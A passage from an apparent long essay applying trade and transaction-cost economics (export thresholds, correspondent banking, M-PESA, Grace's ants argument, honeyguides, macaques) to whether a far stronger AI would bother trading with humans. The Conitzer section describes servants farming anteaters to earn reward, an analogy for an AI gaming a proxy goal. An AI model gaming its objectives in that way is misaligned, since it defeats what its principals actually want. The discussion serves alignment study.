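Standard offers also reduce the cost of dealing with each person, just as a supermarket avoids negotiating with each customer. If an AI spent $1 million on writing a standard offer with clear instructions and automatic tests, and a million people accepted it, the preparation would cost $1 per person. However, standard offers are suited to standard work, and the people who accept them have very little say over the price.

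Intermediaries can take over much of the rest. Stigler described used-car dealers who each sell a thousand cars a year and hear from several thousand possible buyers and sellers, so that ordinary owners don't have to search for each other. A human company could similarly take jobs from an AI, divide them among ten thousand workers and check the results. The AI would pay the company a fee and have only one partner to watch. Coase's commodity exchanges suggest how such a company might keep its workers honest. An exchange makes rules for its members and can bar anyone who breaks them, and most traders obey because access is worth so much to them. The threat of exclusion should work well on people who need the trade, but it would do much less to restrain a dominant party that could manage without the trade.

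The weaker party can also do the work of making the deal, as Sylvania did with its carts. In the hamburger example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, trading saves the human 10,000 joules and the AI only 10. A one-watt device uses 10 joules in ten seconds, so the AI can use very little energy on the deal before it loses by trading. The human can use a thousand times as much.

These replies seem to fully answer the objection about speed taken alone. They work less well for checking, because a stronger party that relies on an intermediary, the weaker party's own word or a program that takes few resources to run has to decide how far to trust that source.

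### When the gap widens

Suppose Freedonia becomes 100 times faster at making both hotdogs and buns. It still gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog, so Sylvania keeps its comparative advantage. But the most time Freedonia can save by trading falls from 4 hours to 2.4 minutes, because it can now make its own hotdogs so quickly. If checking Sylvania's hotdogs still takes five minutes, the trade ends, although nothing in Sylvania has changed. If Freedonia's inspectors also become 100 times faster, checking takes three seconds and the trade continues.

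Counting in buns gives the same answer. Freedonia's best possible gain is worth 15 buns before and after the speed-up, but it used to give up about a third of a bun for five minutes of checking and now gives up 31. In hours, the gain shrinks instead, but in either unit the ratio of G to C falls from 48 to 0.48. The trade is no longer worthwhile once that ratio drops below 1. With noticing included, the ratio that has to exceed 1 is pG/(N + pC).

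A trade is worth making only if the gain exceeds the cost of arranging it. A one-cent gain is enough if the deal costs a tenth of a cent to arrange, but an agent that spends $2 million to arrange a deal worth $1 million loses money.

Whether the time spent on dealing would fall as fast as the gains depends on what that time is spent doing. Drafting an offer, translating it and predicting the other side's reaction are mental work, which a more capable party should do faster. Handling goods, running a physical test or watching a slow partner at work may not speed up nearly as much. Suppose that four of Freedonia's five minutes of checking are thinking and one is physical handling that can't be sped up. At 100 times the original speed, thinking takes 2.4 seconds and handling still takes 60, for a total well below the maximum gain of 144 seconds. At 1,000 times, the maximum gain is 14.4 seconds,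 and handling alone takes more than four times that. The trade becomes impossible once Freedonia is about 236 times faster than at the start.

Sylvania couldn't prevent this just by getting better at hotdogs, because trade can save Freedonia at most the time it would have spent making the hotdogs itself. That is 18 hours at Freedonia's original speed, but only about 65 seconds at 1,000 times that speed. This limit doesn't apply to things Freedonia can't make at any speed, such as a rare mineral or a Sylvanian's memory of where the reefs are.

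Sylvania could also take over the minute of handling, leaving Freedonia with only its own thinking to do. That thinking speeds up along with Freedonia's baking, so G could stay at 60 times C however fast Freedonia became. At 1,000 times the original speed, the trade would be worth at most about 14 seconds of Freedonia's time and still up to 6⅔ hours of Sylvania's, minus the minute of handling, though they couldn't both get their best terms at once.

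## Gains from trade that go unclaimed among people and firms

Freedonia and Sylvania are invented, so we can't use them to learn how often transaction costs stop trade in practice. Economists have studied this question using records of firms, countries and banks. Among firms and countries, the seller usually decides whether reaching a buyer is worth the expense. Banking is closer to the case of the builder and the ants, because large institutions have cut off small ones that wanted to keep dealing with them.

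### The exporter's threshold

Ricardo's theory explains why Portugal exports wine, but it doesn't explain why some Portuguese winemakers would sell only at home. By the late 1990s, economists had found from records of individual factories that many producers export nothing, even in industries that export a lot, and that those that do export tend to be more productive. Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, built the model that most economists now use to explain this pattern.

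In the model, each firm makes its own variety of a product, and some firms need less labour per unit than others. A firm that wants to sell abroad pays freight and tariffs on every unit. It also pays fixed costs, which don't depend on how much it ships, to find foreign buyers and tell them about the product, learn the foreign rules, test and label the product to foreign standards, and set up distribution. These fixed costs cover much of what N and C cover in the engagement condition, but here the party hoping to be noticed pays them.

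Let f_x be the yearly fixed cost of serving one foreign country, and let τ be the number of units a firm must ship for one to arrive. Let σ measure how readily buyers switch between varieties. Melitz assumes that all countries are alike, so a firm's sales in a foreign country are its home sales multiplied by τ^(1−σ), which is less than 1 because the higher delivered price puts some buyers off. After paying for production, the firm keeps 1/σ of what it sells. It therefore exports only if

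home sales × τ^(1−σ) ÷ σ > f_x

Suppose σ is 3, τ is 1.25 and f_x is $400,000. A firm then sells 64 per cent as much abroad as at home and has a third of that foreign revenue left to cover the fixed cost.

| Home sales | Possible sales abroad | Left after production costs | Gain or loss from exporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $192,000 | $64,000 | –$336,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $640,000 | $213,000 | –$187,000 |
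| $1,875,000 | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | 0 |
| $3,000,000 | $1,920,000 | $640,000 | $240,000 |

If every firm has overheads of $100,000 a year, the smallest firm that can survive has home sales of $300,000. To export, a firm needs home sales 6.25 times as large, which in this model means being 2.5 times as productive.

The firm with $1 million in home sales makes something that foreigners would buy for more than it costs to produce and ship. It doesn't export because the $213,000 it would earn above those costs doesn't cover the $400,000 fixed cost of exporting. If the fixed cost fell to $200,000, the threshold for exporting would fall to $937,500 in home sales, and this firm would start exporting without becoming more productive.

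Melitz also shows that without fixed export costs, every firm that sells at home would sell abroad, no matter how high freight costs were. That result depends on his demand curve, in which a few buyers remain at any price. In practice, high enough freight costs can stop trade by themselves. But he cites interviews in which managers worried much more about fixed costs than per-unit costs, and an estimate that Colombian makers of industrial chemicals paid more than $1 million on average to enter export markets.

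### How many firms stay at home

Of the 5.5 million firms operating in the United States in 2000, 4 per cent exported, and the top tenth of those exporters accounted for 96 per cent of the country's exports, according to *Firms in International Trade* by Bernard, Jensen and colleagues. Little has changed since. The Census Bureau's *A Profile of U.S. Importing and Exporting Companies, 2023-2024* (2026) reports that, of the 271,250 exporters identified in 2024, the 2.9 per cent with 500 or more employees accounted for 67.9 per cent of the exports that the bureau could trace to a company.

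The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million small firms, those with 1 to 499 employees, in 2023. Its trade records for that year show about 151,000 exporters of that size, so roughly 2.7 per cent of small firms exported. The records don't give the number of employees for another 119,000 exporters. If all of those were small firms, the rate would be 4.8 per cent.

These rates exaggerate the share of firms that fixed costs keep from exporting, because the total includes restaurants and hairdressers, which have nothing to ship. Manufacturers are a fairer test. Economists long believed, based on a survey, that about 20 per cent of them exported, but that figure now looks too low. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *New Measurement of Export Participation in U.S. Manufacturing*, matched the surveyed firms to customs records. In 2012, 23 per cent of manufacturing firms reported exports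 in the survey, but 39 per cent had exports in the customs records. Most of the exporters the survey missed sold only small amounts abroad. Even 39 per cent is probably too low, since customs records omit manufacturers that export only through wholesalers.

Well over a third of American manufacturers do export, and for many of them the entry cost can't be close to $1 million. In 2024, about 20,000 manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees exported, and their foreign sales averaged roughly $396,000 each. If they kept a third of that, as in the example above, they would need more than seven years to recover a $1 million entry cost.

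Firms also start and stop exporting more often than a large entry cost would suggest. Nearly a third of the exporters that the Census Bureau identified in 2024 had no identified exports the year before. But the firms that exported in both years made 97 per cent of the traceable sales, so large exporters seem to pay for a lasting place in foreign markets, while many small ones fill orders as they arrive.

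Melitz's mechanism is sound, but a firm's size alone doesn't determine whether it trades, because the cost of reaching a buyer varies with the product and the buyer. Armenter and Koren (2015) explain in *Economies of Scale and the Size of Exporters* that if firms differed only in productivity and faced a single threshold, the smallest exporter would have larger total sales than the largest firm that doesn't export. It would be surprising to find an industry sorted that neatly. A maker of specialist violin strings may find its foreign customers through one website, while a much larger maker of concrete blocks never exports because the blocks are heavy and every country has its own.

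### Countries that don't trade with each other

The same reasoning can explain why some countries don't trade with each other. If no firm in one country is productive enough to cover the fixed cost of selling to another, the first country exports nothing to the second. Helpman, Melitz and Rubinstein (2008), in *Estimating Trade Flows*, studied 158 countries between 1970 and 1997 and found that about half of all pairs did not trade in either direction. In 1986, only 11,146 of the 24,806 possible flows from one country to another were above zero.

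To find out why, they separated two effects that ordinary trade statistics combine. A lower cost per unit should lead each exporting firm to sell more, while a lower fixed cost should bring in new exporters but leave existing exporters' sales about the same. They first estimated how the chance of any trade between two countries varied with factors such as distance, language and trade agreements. They used that chance to infer what share of firms exported, then examined what explained the volume of trade after accounting for that share.

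A common language raised the chance that one country exported to another by about 10 percentage points for an otherwise average pair. It had no measurable effect on how much each exporter sold. Free trade agreements followed the same pattern, with a larger effect on whether countries traded. Helpman and his co-authors concluded that both work mainly by reducing fixed costs. Red tape worked in the opposite direction. If starting a business was unusually expensive in both countries, the chance of trade was about 11 points lower. (Their figures on red tape came from 1999, because nobody had collected earlier ones, so this result assumes that countries with heavy regulation in 1999 already had it in 1986.)

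The language result is the most relevant to the weaker party's problem. Sharing a language makes a first conversation easier, and that was apparently enough to start trade between countries that would otherwise have had none, even though it doesn't make their goods cheaper to produce or lighter to ship.

Cost doesn't explain every case in which two countries don't trade. Countries that shared a border were less likely to trade with each other than similar countries that didn't, though those that did trade traded more. Helpman and colleagues attribute the lower likelihood to border conflicts. This is a guess, but a reasonable one. If it is right, some neighbours that could easily have traded were fighting instead.

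Countries that didn't trade with each other mostly had little to gain from starting. World trade grew by about 7.5 per cent a year over the period, and most of the growth came from pairs that had already traded in both directions in 1970. By the end, the average such pair traded about 35 times as much as the average pair that had started with no trade or with trade in one direction only. Indirect trade was also possible. Someone in a country with no direct exports to Paraguay, for example, could sell to a Brazilian firm that did business there.

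### Banks that stopped answering

A small bank in the Caribbean usually can't send dollars abroad by itself. It keeps an account with a larger bank, called a *correspondent*, which makes the payment for it. The small bank needs this service much more than the large bank needs the fees.

Large banks have been withdrawing from correspondent banking. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, measured the withdrawal by counting, for each pair of countries, the banks that had sent or received messages over SWIFT, the network that carries most instructions for international payments. The number of these active correspondents fell by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018. Almost every country lost some, and Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks* reports that Latin America lost the most. With another year of data, the fall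 reached 22 per cent. By 2022, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*, about a quarter of the relationships had gone. The decline slowed in 2024 and 2025 but did not reverse.

Payments kept growing while this was happening. PYMNTS's *Re-Examining The Role Of Correspondent Banking* quotes figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, showing that the value of payments through the network rose by roughly 5 per cent in the latest year, although it had 12 per cent fewer country-to-country routes than in 2011. The banks that stayed connected did more business with each other. The total would not have shown that a small bank had just lost its last correspondent, so anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that the system was healthy.

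Finextra's *Correspondent banking and cross border payments need modernisation* attributes the large banks' departure partly to "de-risking", in which banks avoid places where they fear legal or regulatory trouble. A correspondent can face heavy penalties if criminals move money through it, so it has to check each small bank's customers and controls. Much of that work is the same whether the small bank sends $1 million a year or $1 billion. If checking costs $50,000 a year and the correspondent earns a tenth of a per cent on each payment, a small bank must send $50 million a year to cover that cost.

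Those figures are only an illustration, and the SWIFT data don't show what any relationship earned. Some large banks may have dropped profitable customers because one scandal could cost more than years of fees. Either way, a dealing cost drove the large banks away, since the fear of a penalty is part of the cost of policing a deal. Governments created much of that cost by making banks answerable for their customers' customers. The small banks had not become worse at banking, and governments could make them worth serving again by changing the rules.

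The people at the far end face higher costs and longer delays as a result. According to a BIS speech from November 2025, sending $200 across a border cost an average of 6.5 per cent, or $13, in early 2025, and international payments were several times more expensive than domestic ones. The loss of correspondents is only one possible reason for the higher cost. Rice and her co-authors also warned that people who lose access may turn to unregulated channels, which preserve some of the gains from exchange but are more dangerous.

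### What happened when sending money became cheap

If costs keep weak parties out, lowering those costs should bring them in. Trade agreements offer some evidence. In the 1980s data that Helpman and colleagues used, two countries were about 15 percentage points more likely to trade if both belonged to the world trade system than if neither did. But countries choose when to join, and those preparing to trade more may be more likely to apply.

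Before 2007, a worker in Nairobi, Kenya, who wanted to send money to a village often had to carry it there or trust a bus driver with it. Banks had little reason to open branches for people with very small balances. In 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, which lets customers hand cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, and send the value by text message. Because the shops and phones were already there, serving one more poor customer cost very little. Within a few years most Kenyan households were using M-PESA.

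The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated M-PESA's long-run effects in *Science* in 2016. They surveyed the same households repeatedly and compared those that gained many nearby agents in the early years with those that gained few. They estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 per cent of Kenya's total, out of poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business or retail work. The gains were larger in households headed by women.

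In 2019 Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere criticized these findings in the Review of African Political Economy, arguing that Suri and Jack had ignored small businesses that fail, existing traders who lose customers to new ones, rising debt, and the profits that flow to Safaricom's shareholders. The point about displaced traders is serious, because if a new stall takes half its customers from the stall next door, counting only the new stallholder's income overstates the benefit. It is also hard to be sure that agents didn't set up where incomes were about to rise anyway, although the repeated surveys help.

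The dispute is mostly about how much poverty fell, and it does little to weaken the evidence on exclusion. Millions of people who had been too expensive to serve became customers once Safaricom had a cheap way to collect a small fee from each of them. They had not first become richer or more productive, and Safaricom did not need to become kinder.

### What the excluded keep

A firm below Melitz's export threshold still sells at home. Two countries that don't trade with each other still trade with others, and a Kenyan without a phone in 2006 still owned her livestock. These parties missed out on something useful when they were ignored, but they rarely lost what they already had.

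Small banks are more exposed, because a bank that can't make foreign payments may lose the customers who need them. Firms can also close because of trade they don't take part in. When Melitz opens his model economy to trade, the most productive firms expand to serve foreign buyers and hire more workers. This raises real wages, and the least productive firms close because they can't afford to pay them. This happens without anyone refusing to deal with those firms or trying to harm them, because stronger firms have a more valuable use for the labour that every firm needs.

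That outcome is tolerable, and in Melitz's model it makes people better off on average, because workers survive their firm's closure and move to employers who pay more. The expanding firm has to attract them with wages, and courts and police would stop it from seizing its failed rival's building or forcing the staff to work in a new factory. All the evidence on firms and banks comes from places where such protection mostly holds. It supports the claim that strong parties often pass over weak ones when dealing with them is expensive, but it doesn't show how the weak would fare without the law. Many Native Americans lacked that protection and lost their land despite generations of trade.

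## Why people do not trade with ants

Grace (2023) thinks nobody trades with ants because people can't talk to them. Exporters and banks, by contrast, often pass over partners they could talk to if it were worth the expense. Grace was answering people who say that a powerful AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. As she understands them, they assume that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything worth buying, and that if ants did, people would just take it.

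Grace disagrees on both points. Ants could clean the inside of pipes and the outside of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, tunnel under a lawn so that a pipe can be laid without digging it up, or check whether something is smouldering inside a wall. People could steal hardly any of this. Someone who conquers an anthill gets some dirt and a few crumbs, because the valuable thing is work the ants haven't done yet.

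Forcing ants to work would require communication as much as trading with them would, because they would have to understand the threat. If an ant can't understand that it will get sugar for cleaning a pipe, it also can't understand that it will be killed for refusing.

Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done, or that they would pay for it. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and lasting identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. In terms of the engagement condition, she thinks the gross gain, G, is positive but the dealing cost, C, is too high for any deal.

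### Five dollars a day

Grace backs this up with an estimate. She found an online figure of about 2 milligrams of food per ant per day, or 2 kilograms for a colony of a million. That much sugar costs about $3. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so she guessed it would take $5 to tempt a colony away from looking after itself.

She based her estimate of how much work a colony can do on meat ants, which take "weeks" to strip an animal carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), the colony moves about 70 grams a day. She estimated that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than one torn-up bread roll, or about 50 grams. So a colony could clean the floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

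Ants cost $5 a day and a cleaner costs $35 an hour, so the comparison depends on how long the floor takes to sweep, which Grace doesn't estimate. Five dollars buys about eight and a half minutes of a cleaner's time. The table shows what one day of ants would save on three jobs, at her price and at ten times her price. The sweeping times and the cost of the pipe are invented.

| Job, if a person does it | Person's cost | Saving if the ants cost $5 | Saving if the ants cost $50 |
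|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping for 5 minutes | $2.92 | –$2.08 | –$47.08 |
| Sweeping for 15 minutes | $8.75 | $3.75 | –$41.25 |
| Opening a wall to clear a pipe | $1,000 | $995 | $950 |

The cafeteria estimate rests almost entirely on guesses, but Grace's estimate for the pipe could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer. She picked sweeping because it is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. Her argument needs only one job where they have a large advantage, and it is hard to believe that no such job exists.

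Her figures also fit together oddly. The owner would hand over 2 kilograms of food to have 70 grams of crumbs cleared away. But a wild colony has to bring home whatever it eats, so one that eats 2 kilograms a day must be able to collect about that much. Either only a small part of the colony was working on the bandicoot, or a million ants eat far less than 2 kilograms. Both possibilities help Grace, since the ants would do more work or cost less to feed. (Much of what ants collect is liquid, though, and gathering nectar is not the same as shifting crumbs.)

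### Honey in the garden

The smallest bargain Grace considers requires no work from the ants. If people could tell the ants in a house that they would get a plate of honey in the garden, or just be spared, if they all left, both sides would gain. The ants would need some idea of a place, of leaving it and of what would follow, but not of what a house is for. Grace therefore doubts that a weaker party has to share most of a stronger party's concepts before they can trade, and she thinks this answers the worry that humans couldn't follow an AI's thinking.

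A party with no useful skills can still have something to sell, such as its agreement to leave. Suppose ants would leave a house in exchange for $2 worth of honey, while poison and an afternoon's work would cost the owner $40. The owner saves $38 by dealing with the ants, and the ants survive.

The ants could get at most $40, because above that the owner would do better to kill them. If someone invents a trap that kills them for $3, the most they could get falls to $3.

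Giving ants honey for leaving a kitchen also gives them a reason to come back. A colony that has learned to get honey this way will return for more, and so may the colony next door. An owner who foresaw this would give honey only after a week without ants. That is still a simple deal, but the ants would have to connect honey on Sunday with having stayed outside since Monday, which is harder than what Grace's version requires.

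### Partners who understand a little

Some animals understand people slightly, so we can see how far a little communication goes. In parts of Africa, a wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. It chatters to get someone's attention, then flies from tree to tree towards the nest. People calm the bees with smoke and chop the nest open, which the bird can't do. They take the honey, and the bird eats wax.

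Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique summon honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. To test whether the call matters, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, went on experimental honey hunts and played recordings of the call, of hunters shouting arbitrary words, or of a different bird. A honeyguide led the party about 33 per cent of the time after the other sounds and about 66 per cent after the call. The chance of being shown a nest rose from 17 to 54 per cent. The call also seems to have made the birds more reliable guides, since these figures suggest that a bird that started guiding got the party to a nest about half the time after the other sounds and about four-fifths of the time after the call. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) stresses that nobody had trained these birds or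 forced them to help.

This is good evidence for Grace's view that trade needs few shared concepts. How people reward the birds varies, however. VOA reports that the Yao clean the honeycomb and lay it out on leaves for the bird. In *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*, Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014) found that honeyguides increased the rate of finding nests by 560 per cent for the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and estimated that the Hadza got 8 to 10 per cent of their diet with the birds' help. Yet the Hadza hid, buried or burned the comb so that the birds would stay hungry and guide again.

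Honeyguides don't seem able to do much when people leave them no wax. In some places people say that a cheated bird takes revenge by leading the hunter to a dangerous animal. Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, looked at hundreds of honeyguide trips and found three that led to snakes and one to a dead mammal. The birds had behaved just as they do when guiding to bees, and the researchers think punishment is unlikely. Even when people do leave wax, it may go to a bird that didn't help them. *Guides and cheats* describes honeyguides that arrive after the hunters have gone and eat wax from a nest they did not help find.

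Monkeys can learn to do something closer to buying. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) quoted Adam Smith's claim that no one had ever seen two dogs deliberately swap bones, then described how they had taught captive-born capuchin monkeys to use small aluminium discs as money for food. In each session, a monkey had 12 discs and could spend them one at a time with either of two experimenters, who offered different foods.

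With three of the monkeys, the researchers then doubled the amount of apple that a disc would buy. They also cut the budget to 9 or 10 discs, so that each monkey could afford roughly its old diet but not much more. Two moved their spending towards apple, one from 47 to 69 per cent of its discs and the other from 42 to 64 per cent. The third still spent about half its discs on apple, and may have been ignoring prices.

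The experiment had only three monkeys, but two of them clearly responded to a price. The monkeys had nothing to sell, because the experimenters supplied both the discs and the food and received data in return. The experiment is evidence that some animals can learn to exchange, but it does not show whether anyone would find it worthwhile to exchange with them outside a laboratory.

The long-tailed macaques at Uluwatu Temple in Bali can trade with people because they steal things that people want back. A macaque snatches a visitor's glasses, phone or flip-flop and keeps it until someone, usually a member of the temple staff, offers enough food in exchange. For *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021), Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed these encounters on 273 days. Adults succeeded in 69 per cent of their attempted robberies and 92 per cent of their attempts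 to barter, compared with 39 and 72 per cent for juveniles.

The older macaques have also learned what people value. The researchers ranked the stolen objects by how often people tried to get them back, from 8 per cent for empty containers to 99 per cent for electronics and wallets. When offered a choice between a hat or shoe and a pair of glasses or a phone, adult monkeys took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials. Juveniles did so in 45, not much better than chance. Adults holding something valuable also waited for more food before giving it up. A macaque has no use for a phone, so it must have learned the phone's value from how people behave.

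The visitor gains by swapping a cracker for her glasses, but she would have been better off if there had been no monkeys. Like Grace's plate of honey, the food rewards the animal for ending a nuisance and so encourages it to cause another. The practice has probably gone on for at least 30 years, presumably because nobody is willing to shoot temple monkeys for stealing sunglasses.

Human strangers have reportedly traded without speaking to each other. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, described how merchants from Carthage traded on the African coast beyond Gibraltar. They laid out their goods on the beach, went back to their ships and raised a column of smoke. The local people came down, put gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the Carthaginians were satisfied, they took the gold and sailed away. If they weren't, they returned to their ships and waited for more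 gold. According to Herodotus, neither side cheated.

Later travellers told similar stories of *silent trade* from other places, often at second hand. In 1974 the historian Paulo de Moraes Farias questioned the evidence for it in the West African gold trade, and some of the stories may be legend, but the procedure is plausible. It needs no common language, though it does need a good deal of common understanding, since both sides have to see that gold beside a pile of cloth is an offer. It would also work only for things that people can inspect on the spot, so probably not for services such as roofing. These limits fit the finding by Helpman and his co-authors that a common language makes trade between countries more likely.

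### Work without instructions

People already use ants to protect fruit trees from pests. According to *1-Octanol emitted by Oecophylla smaragdina weaver ants repels and deters oviposition*, growers in Asia set up a weaver ant nest in one tree and run bamboo poles to the surrounding trees so the ants can patrol the whole orchard. A Chinese botanical work described the method in the year 304. The ants eat insect pests, and their smell discourages fruit flies from laying eggs.

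*Ecosystem Services from Edible Insects in Agricultural Systems* reports that ants protected Thai pomelos and a mixture of Vietnamese citrus fruits as well as chemicals did. Because ants were much cheaper, growers' profits rose by up to 47 per cent. Chemicals often give higher yields, though, and *The effects of ants on pest control* reports that ants can also harm a crop, so growers have to match the ant species to the plant.

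The growers do not instruct the ants. They found something that weaver ants do anyway and put the ants where it was useful. This method will not get ants to clean a pipe or carry glue to a crack, so Grace is right that much possible work goes undone because people cannot give ants instructions. But she goes too far when she says that ants are useless to people only because the two happen to be unable to communicate, since growers have used ants for at least 1,700 years without solving that problem.

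People use ants, but it would be a stretch to call this trade. *The oral repellent* mentions that people in China sold ant nests for pest control, but the ants were the goods being sold. In Thailand and Laos, people also eat the larvae and pupae. The closest thing to trade with ants is an experiment in an Italian pear orchard, described in *New Tools for Conservation Biological Control*. Some plants produce nectar that attracts ants, which then defend the plant against other insects. Pear trees don't, so the researchers gave the ants artificial nectaries as a substitute. This kind of exchange between plants and ants works even though plants can't negotiate or make promises.

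Honeybees have slightly better terms. A beekeeper gives a colony a dry box, takes much of its honey and often feeds it sugar syrup in return. A colony may leave if the box is unsuitable, so even without any negotiation, the beekeeper has a reason to house and feed the bees well enough that they stay. Some beekeepers weaken this protection by clipping the queen's wings so that she can't fly off with a swarm.

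### On human terms

People who replied to Grace's essay pointed out that humans communicate with many animals and still don't trade with them. A dog can learn what to do for a biscuit, but a film dog gets the same biscuit even if its trainer earns millions, and if dogs of one kind won't cooperate, people breed another kind that will. Researchers can communicate with chimpanzees too, but keeping one costs more than $20,000 a year, and one commenter doubted that a chimpanzee could do anything worth that much, especially since it might attack someone.

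Two animals that help people catch fish illustrate this. Traditional fishermen in China and Japan use trained cormorants, and tie a cord around each bird's throat so it can't swallow the larger fish. In southern Brazil, wild dolphins drive shoals of mullet towards the shore, and fishermen wait for movements they read as a signal before throwing their nets. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the nets break up the shoals and make the fish easier for the dolphins to catch, though the murky water has made this hard to confirm. In one population, the dolphins that cooperate also survive better, because they drown in fishing nets less often.

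Cormorants and dolphins both understand what people want, at least well enough to be useful, but only the dolphin can swim away, because the cormorant is kept on a string.

Breeding goes further than the string. Sylvania would not accept fewer than 1.5 buns for a hotdog, but if Freedonia could breed Sylvanians who were content with one, that limit would no longer protect them. Dogs, which descend from wolves, accept a biscuit where a wolf would presumably want more.

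Grace still has a point that poor communication alone can prevent a trade. One commenter would happily give a dog treats in exchange for not eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but can't explain the deal to the dog.

So better communication would allow some deals, but people might still choose not to make them. It would also make threats possible. A colony that understood "clean this pipe or we will pour boiling water into your nest" might be worse off than one that understood nothing. Grace argues that people can't take ants' labour by force, but this is true partly because of the language barrier she would like to remove.

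Another objection is that ants couldn't keep their side of a bargain. Grace concedes this, but for many jobs it wouldn't matter. A capuchin hands over a disc and gets its apple a few seconds later, so neither side has to rely on a promise. An owner could give the ants sugar each time they cleared a stretch of pipe. Ants share food within the colony, so the ant that ate the sugar needn't be the one that did the work. Promises matter more in the deal over the house, where the owner is paying the ants to stay away next week. Paying at the end of the week protects the owner, but then the ants have to trust the owner to bring the honey, and the Hadza's burned honeycomb shows that such trust can be misplaced.

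A third group of replies concerned sabotage. One commenter guessed that between 0.1 and 20 per cent of humans would do everything they could to hurt a stronger party that told them to leave or die. The same commenter wouldn't deal with intelligent ants if even 1 per cent of them (10,000 in a colony of a million) might react by chewing through electrical wires or spreading themselves thinly through the bed.

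The risk of damage by angry ants is a cost to weigh with the others. If the deal over the house saves the owner $38 and there is a one in ten chance that angry ants will do $200 of damage, the expected damage is $20 and the deal is still worth making. At one in five, the expected damage is $40 and the deal is not worth making. Poisoning the colony might also leave angry survivors, and ants that expect a plate of honey would have some reason to restrain the troublemakers.

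In the known cases, people wrecked the arrangement. At Twofold Bay in Australia, orcas herded whales towards human hunters and got a share of the meat. According to van der Wal and colleagues, this cooperation probably lasted almost 100 years. Then European settlers killed two of the cooperating orcas, and many others left. The settlers also forced the Indigenous people to move away.

### What the ants would ask for

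In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a more ambitious arrangement than one in which ants want only honey and survival. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests as the ants themselves understand them. Through seven short imaginary memoirs by humans in the ants' service, he explores his main question, which is whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI that is as far above them as they are above ants.

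In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing colonies, they keep building bridges because they have never studied disease. In the next case, the humans have more freedom, and they want the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies so much that they farm anteaters, release them beside the nests and spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance because they have no concept of a farm.

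Tighter rules cause different problems. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an infection. Humans who may only act in ways ants would recognise can steer sick ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In both cases the fungus spreads. By the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences is debating what ants would want if they understood physics, and has decided to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doesn't think any version is completely satisfactory.

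Trade requires much less of the ants than this. To accept a plate of honey, they only have to prefer it to staying in the kitchen, not have a view on what would be best for ants in general. Grace's smallest bargain therefore avoids Conitzer's problem, but larger ones don't. If ants paid people for each dead anteater, people would have the same reason to farm anteaters. Ants also couldn't buy an antifungal, because they would have no way of asking for it, even though it might be worth far more to them than honey and be easy for people to provide.

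### When people stop following

The honeyguide offers the best chance to separate communication, commitment and usefulness, because each has been weak or missing somewhere.

Some gains don't require communication. Even when Spottiswoode's party played the wrong sound, a honeyguide led them on about a third of the hunts, and weaver ants protect fruit without any signal. But communication is necessary to get the weaker party to do work it wouldn't do anyway, or to make a deal in which it agrees to get out of the way.

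Commitment seems less important than the objection about ants suggests. The Hadza try hard not to reward honeyguides, and the birds still guide them, perhaps because they find enough scraps. But the birds must get some return in the long run. Van der Wal and colleagues mention many anecdotal reports that honeyguides no longer regularly guide people in places where people stopped responding to them generations ago. In general, partners need promises when one side has to act long before it gets anything, but not when each exchange is worthwhile on its own.

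All of the arrangements require the weaker party to be useful to the stronger one, if usefulness includes things like a researcher's data or the return of a stolen phone. How useful the weaker party is depends on what else the stronger party could use. Van der Wal and colleagues report that people may lose interest in honeyguides once they can keep bees or get sugar elsewhere, and that rifles, motorboats and exploding harpoons reduced hunters' need for wolves, dolphins and orcas. In many parts of Africa, honeyguides still try to lead people who no longer know how to respond or no longer care to.

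The use doesn't have to be economic. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers and found that following honeyguides is still common there, mainly among boys who do it for fun while herding cattle. Where people have stopped, the birds have lost a source of wax, but they feed mostly on insects, and conservationists don't consider the species threatened.

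## Whether advanced AI would find humans legible enough to trade with

Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails because an AI could talk to people. She writes that humans would be in the ants' position only if they were better than AI at many tasks and the AI was willing to pay them well but unable to tell them so.

Her reply is strengthened by the fact that AI systems learn from what people write. Someone who wanted to hire ants would first have to find out what ants like, whereas an AI that wanted a pipe cleared could draw on a vast record of people hiring plumbers, including cases that ended in court. People also already have money, invoices, references and small-claims courts, so the AI wouldn't have to invent a way of dealing with them.

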